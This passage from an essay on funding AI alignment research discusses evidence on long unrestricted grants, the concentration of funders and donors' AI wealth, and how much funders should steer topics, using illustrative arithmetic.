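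|---|---|
| All research papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work, allowing for age | 35% more |

The last row makes the result more convincing, because if Hughes had simply picked better scientists, they should have had more successes without more flops. The Hughes scientists also changed topics more after their appointment, used newer keywords and attracted citations from a wider range of journals. All this fits the idea that they took more risks. But the 35% increase in flops is slightly smaller than the increase in papers overall, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed.

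The study can't show how much of the difference came from freedom. Hughes didn't choose its scientists at random, and Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the candidates who narrowly missed out. They could adjust for things they could measure, such as earlier papers and funding, but not for promise that the Hughes judges saw in an interview. Hughes scientists also had much larger research budgets, better feedback and annual meetings with one another, so a funder that copied only the longer grants might see a much smaller effect.

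When Hughes scientists applied to NIH between 2003 and 2008, reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than the prize winners' proposals. The reviewers may have disliked risky ideas. The Hughes scientists may also have saved their best ideas for their Hughes funding and sent NIH the rest.

Azoulay and colleagues were testing Manso's theory that a funder encourages exploration by tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. Under this theory, the funder should commit in advance to keep supporting researchers after poor early results, even if cutting them off would look sensible at the time. This conflicts with paying a theorist for four months and deciding on the rest after a review. A short first grant makes sense when the funder knows little about the applicant, but Hughes appointed scientists who already had a strong independent record. An alignment funder that keeps using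 short grants after a theorist has proved their ability may collect information it no longer needs and get more cautious research.

Longer grants may not encourage researchers with insecure jobs to take more risks. In a national survey, Myers and Tham (2023, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*) asked academics how a hypothetical grant with randomly varied terms would change their research. Only those with tenure were more willing to take risks when the grant was longer. Longer and larger grants both made respondents less concerned with speed, which suggests that some scientists hurry because they need the next grant. The effects were generally small, and responses to hypothetical grants may not match what researchers would do with real ones. Still, few independent alignment researchers have job security comparable to tenure, so an extra year of funding may not persuade them to attempt something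 that could leave them with no results and no job.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies covers alignment. Nobody seems to have published a count of alignment research by topic before and after a large call for proposals, so the claim that Open Philanthropy or UK AISI changed the field's direction is still based on impressions.

Someone could estimate the effect of Open Philanthropy's starred topics by counting published papers. Suppose papers on those topics rose from 40 to 80 in the two years after the call, while papers on similar topics without a star rose from 40 to 60. The stars might then explain about 20 of the 80. Even this estimate would probably be too high, because the foundation starred topics that it found promising, and other people may have found them promising for the same reasons. News also affects what researchers choose. If an AI system deceives its developers,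 more researchers will study deception whether or not a funder has asked for work on it.

Earlier papers by the people publishing on a starred topic would be more revealing. If most of these people were new to alignment, the call would have worked mainly by bringing researchers into the field, and critics would have less to complain about. If many had been working on theory, the critics would have a case. The foundation could add its own records of who applied, what they proposed, and how the proposal changed between the first 300 words and the grant. It could also follow rejected applicants to see whether they kept their topics, changed them or left the field.

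### One large funder, and donors with AI wealth

Any one evaluator's bias matters more when researchers can't seek funding elsewhere, which is often the case in alignment. Coefficient Giving is so much larger than most other funders that if its staff don't understand a line of work, that work may go largely unfunded.

More donors won't necessarily get more unusual proposals funded. Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but they rely on a very small number of advisers to find and check opportunities. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance of recognising a good but unusual proposal. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 41% (1 − 0.9^5), but if all five rely on the same adviser,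 the chance is still 10%.

A large funder's donor can also rule out topics that its staff like. In the review, plex accepts that Dustin Moskovitz may refuse to fund work he doesn't want to defend, such as policy groups willing to work with the political right, or community-building among rationalists, an online movement interested in better reasoning. But plex asks Coefficient to publish a list of the projects its grantmakers would support if they could. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, posts by Muehlhauser, made a similar request. The commenter didn't object if Moskovitz's foundation was closed to right-of-centre policy work, but thought that such an important funder had to be open about what it wouldn't support. Otherwise other donors won't know there is a gap, and may mistake a donor's preference for a judgment that the work is bad.

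Donors who made their money from AI may also discourage some research conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI already contribute to the Alignment Project, and their staff may become some of the largest donors to the field. A researcher who depends on them has a reason to avoid concluding that one of these companies is unsafe, or that its approach to alignment can't work. Even without threatening anyone, donors may find research that fits their company's approach more convincing, as other evaluators do with subjects they know. This argument rests on incentives, and plex's review gives no example of a researcher who lost a grant for criticising a company.

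Suppose an organisation wants to publish such a criticism and thinks there is a 5% chance that any given funder would withdraw in response. If one funder pays 80% of its budget, there is a 5% chance that the organisation has to close. If four funders each pay 20% and decide independently, the chance of losing at least three of them is only about 1 in 2,000. But if all four hold shares in the company and react in the same way, the chance is 5% again. An organisation that wants to be independent should therefore consider where its donors' wealth comes from as well as how many donors it has. It can also ask for several years' funding in advance, since a donor can't withdraw what it has already paid.

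### How much a funder should steer

A funder can answer the critics by saying that a call for proposals is meant to steer research. Open Philanthropy explained which risks worried it and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to those risks, so applicants who disagreed at least knew what they disagreed with. Even if a call stated no preferences, journals, universities and AI companies would still influence what researchers work on. Newcomers in particular need some idea of which problems are worth their time.

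*What's wrong with grantmaking?* argues that large funders steer research too little. It says, based on conversations with grantmakers, that they seem to have no explicit written strategy for success to compare proposals against. It recommends that funders such as Coefficient and Longview hire full-time strategists to decide what AI safety needs and in what order. The essay has a conflict of interest, because it also advertises a job of this kind at Atlas Computing and invites readers to support the organisation. Outsiders could find mistakes in a written strategy, but if funders all followed the same one, they would neglect the same problems.

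The case for steering doesn't justify putting everything into the favourite area, because each extra grant in a crowded area usually adds less. Suppose the *n*th grant for experiments is worth 10/*n* and the *n*th grant for theory is worth 3/*n*. The first experiment is then more than three times as valuable as the first theory project. With 100 grants to make, the funder does best when the last grant in each area is worth the same:

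10/77 ≈ 3/23 ≈ 0.13

The funder should therefore fund 77 experiments and 23 theory projects. If it funded 95 experiments and 5 theory projects, the 95th experiment would be worth about 0.11, while a sixth theory project would be worth 0.5. A funder can think Wentworth is badly wrong about the value of current work and still be spending too little on what he recommends. The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if there aren't 23 competent theory proposals or if nobody can identify them.

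Evaluators with different views could help funders identify worthwhile proposals. plex guesses that a single Coefficient grantmaker who deeply understood the theoretical problems, and could explain them patiently to sceptical colleagues, would roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. plex already favours such work, but the colleague's account of Mendel makes a large effect plausible. The new evaluator would need a budget, or at least the right to approve some grants alone. If two people with opposite views must agree on every grant, they will approve only what both find acceptable, which is likely to be conventional. Since many suitable people don't want to give up research, regranting may be the easiest way to give them a budget.

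More independent funders would give both unusual and harmful ideas more chances of support, because a project can go ahead even if only one funder judges it worthwhile. For harmful projects, this problem is called the unilateralist's curse. It is less of a concern for theoretical work, such as defining deception, than for work that could make models more capable. A funder could therefore support low-risk theory on the strength of one enthusiastic evaluation but require wider agreement for projects that could do serious harm.

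Unrestricted support does the most to remove the pressure to choose quick, measurable problems. It also makes the initial choice of researchers more important, because the funder gives up most of its later control. The Hughes results are encouraging for researchers who already have a strong record, but they give no evidence that unrestricted support would work for someone who hasn't yet started a first alignment project.
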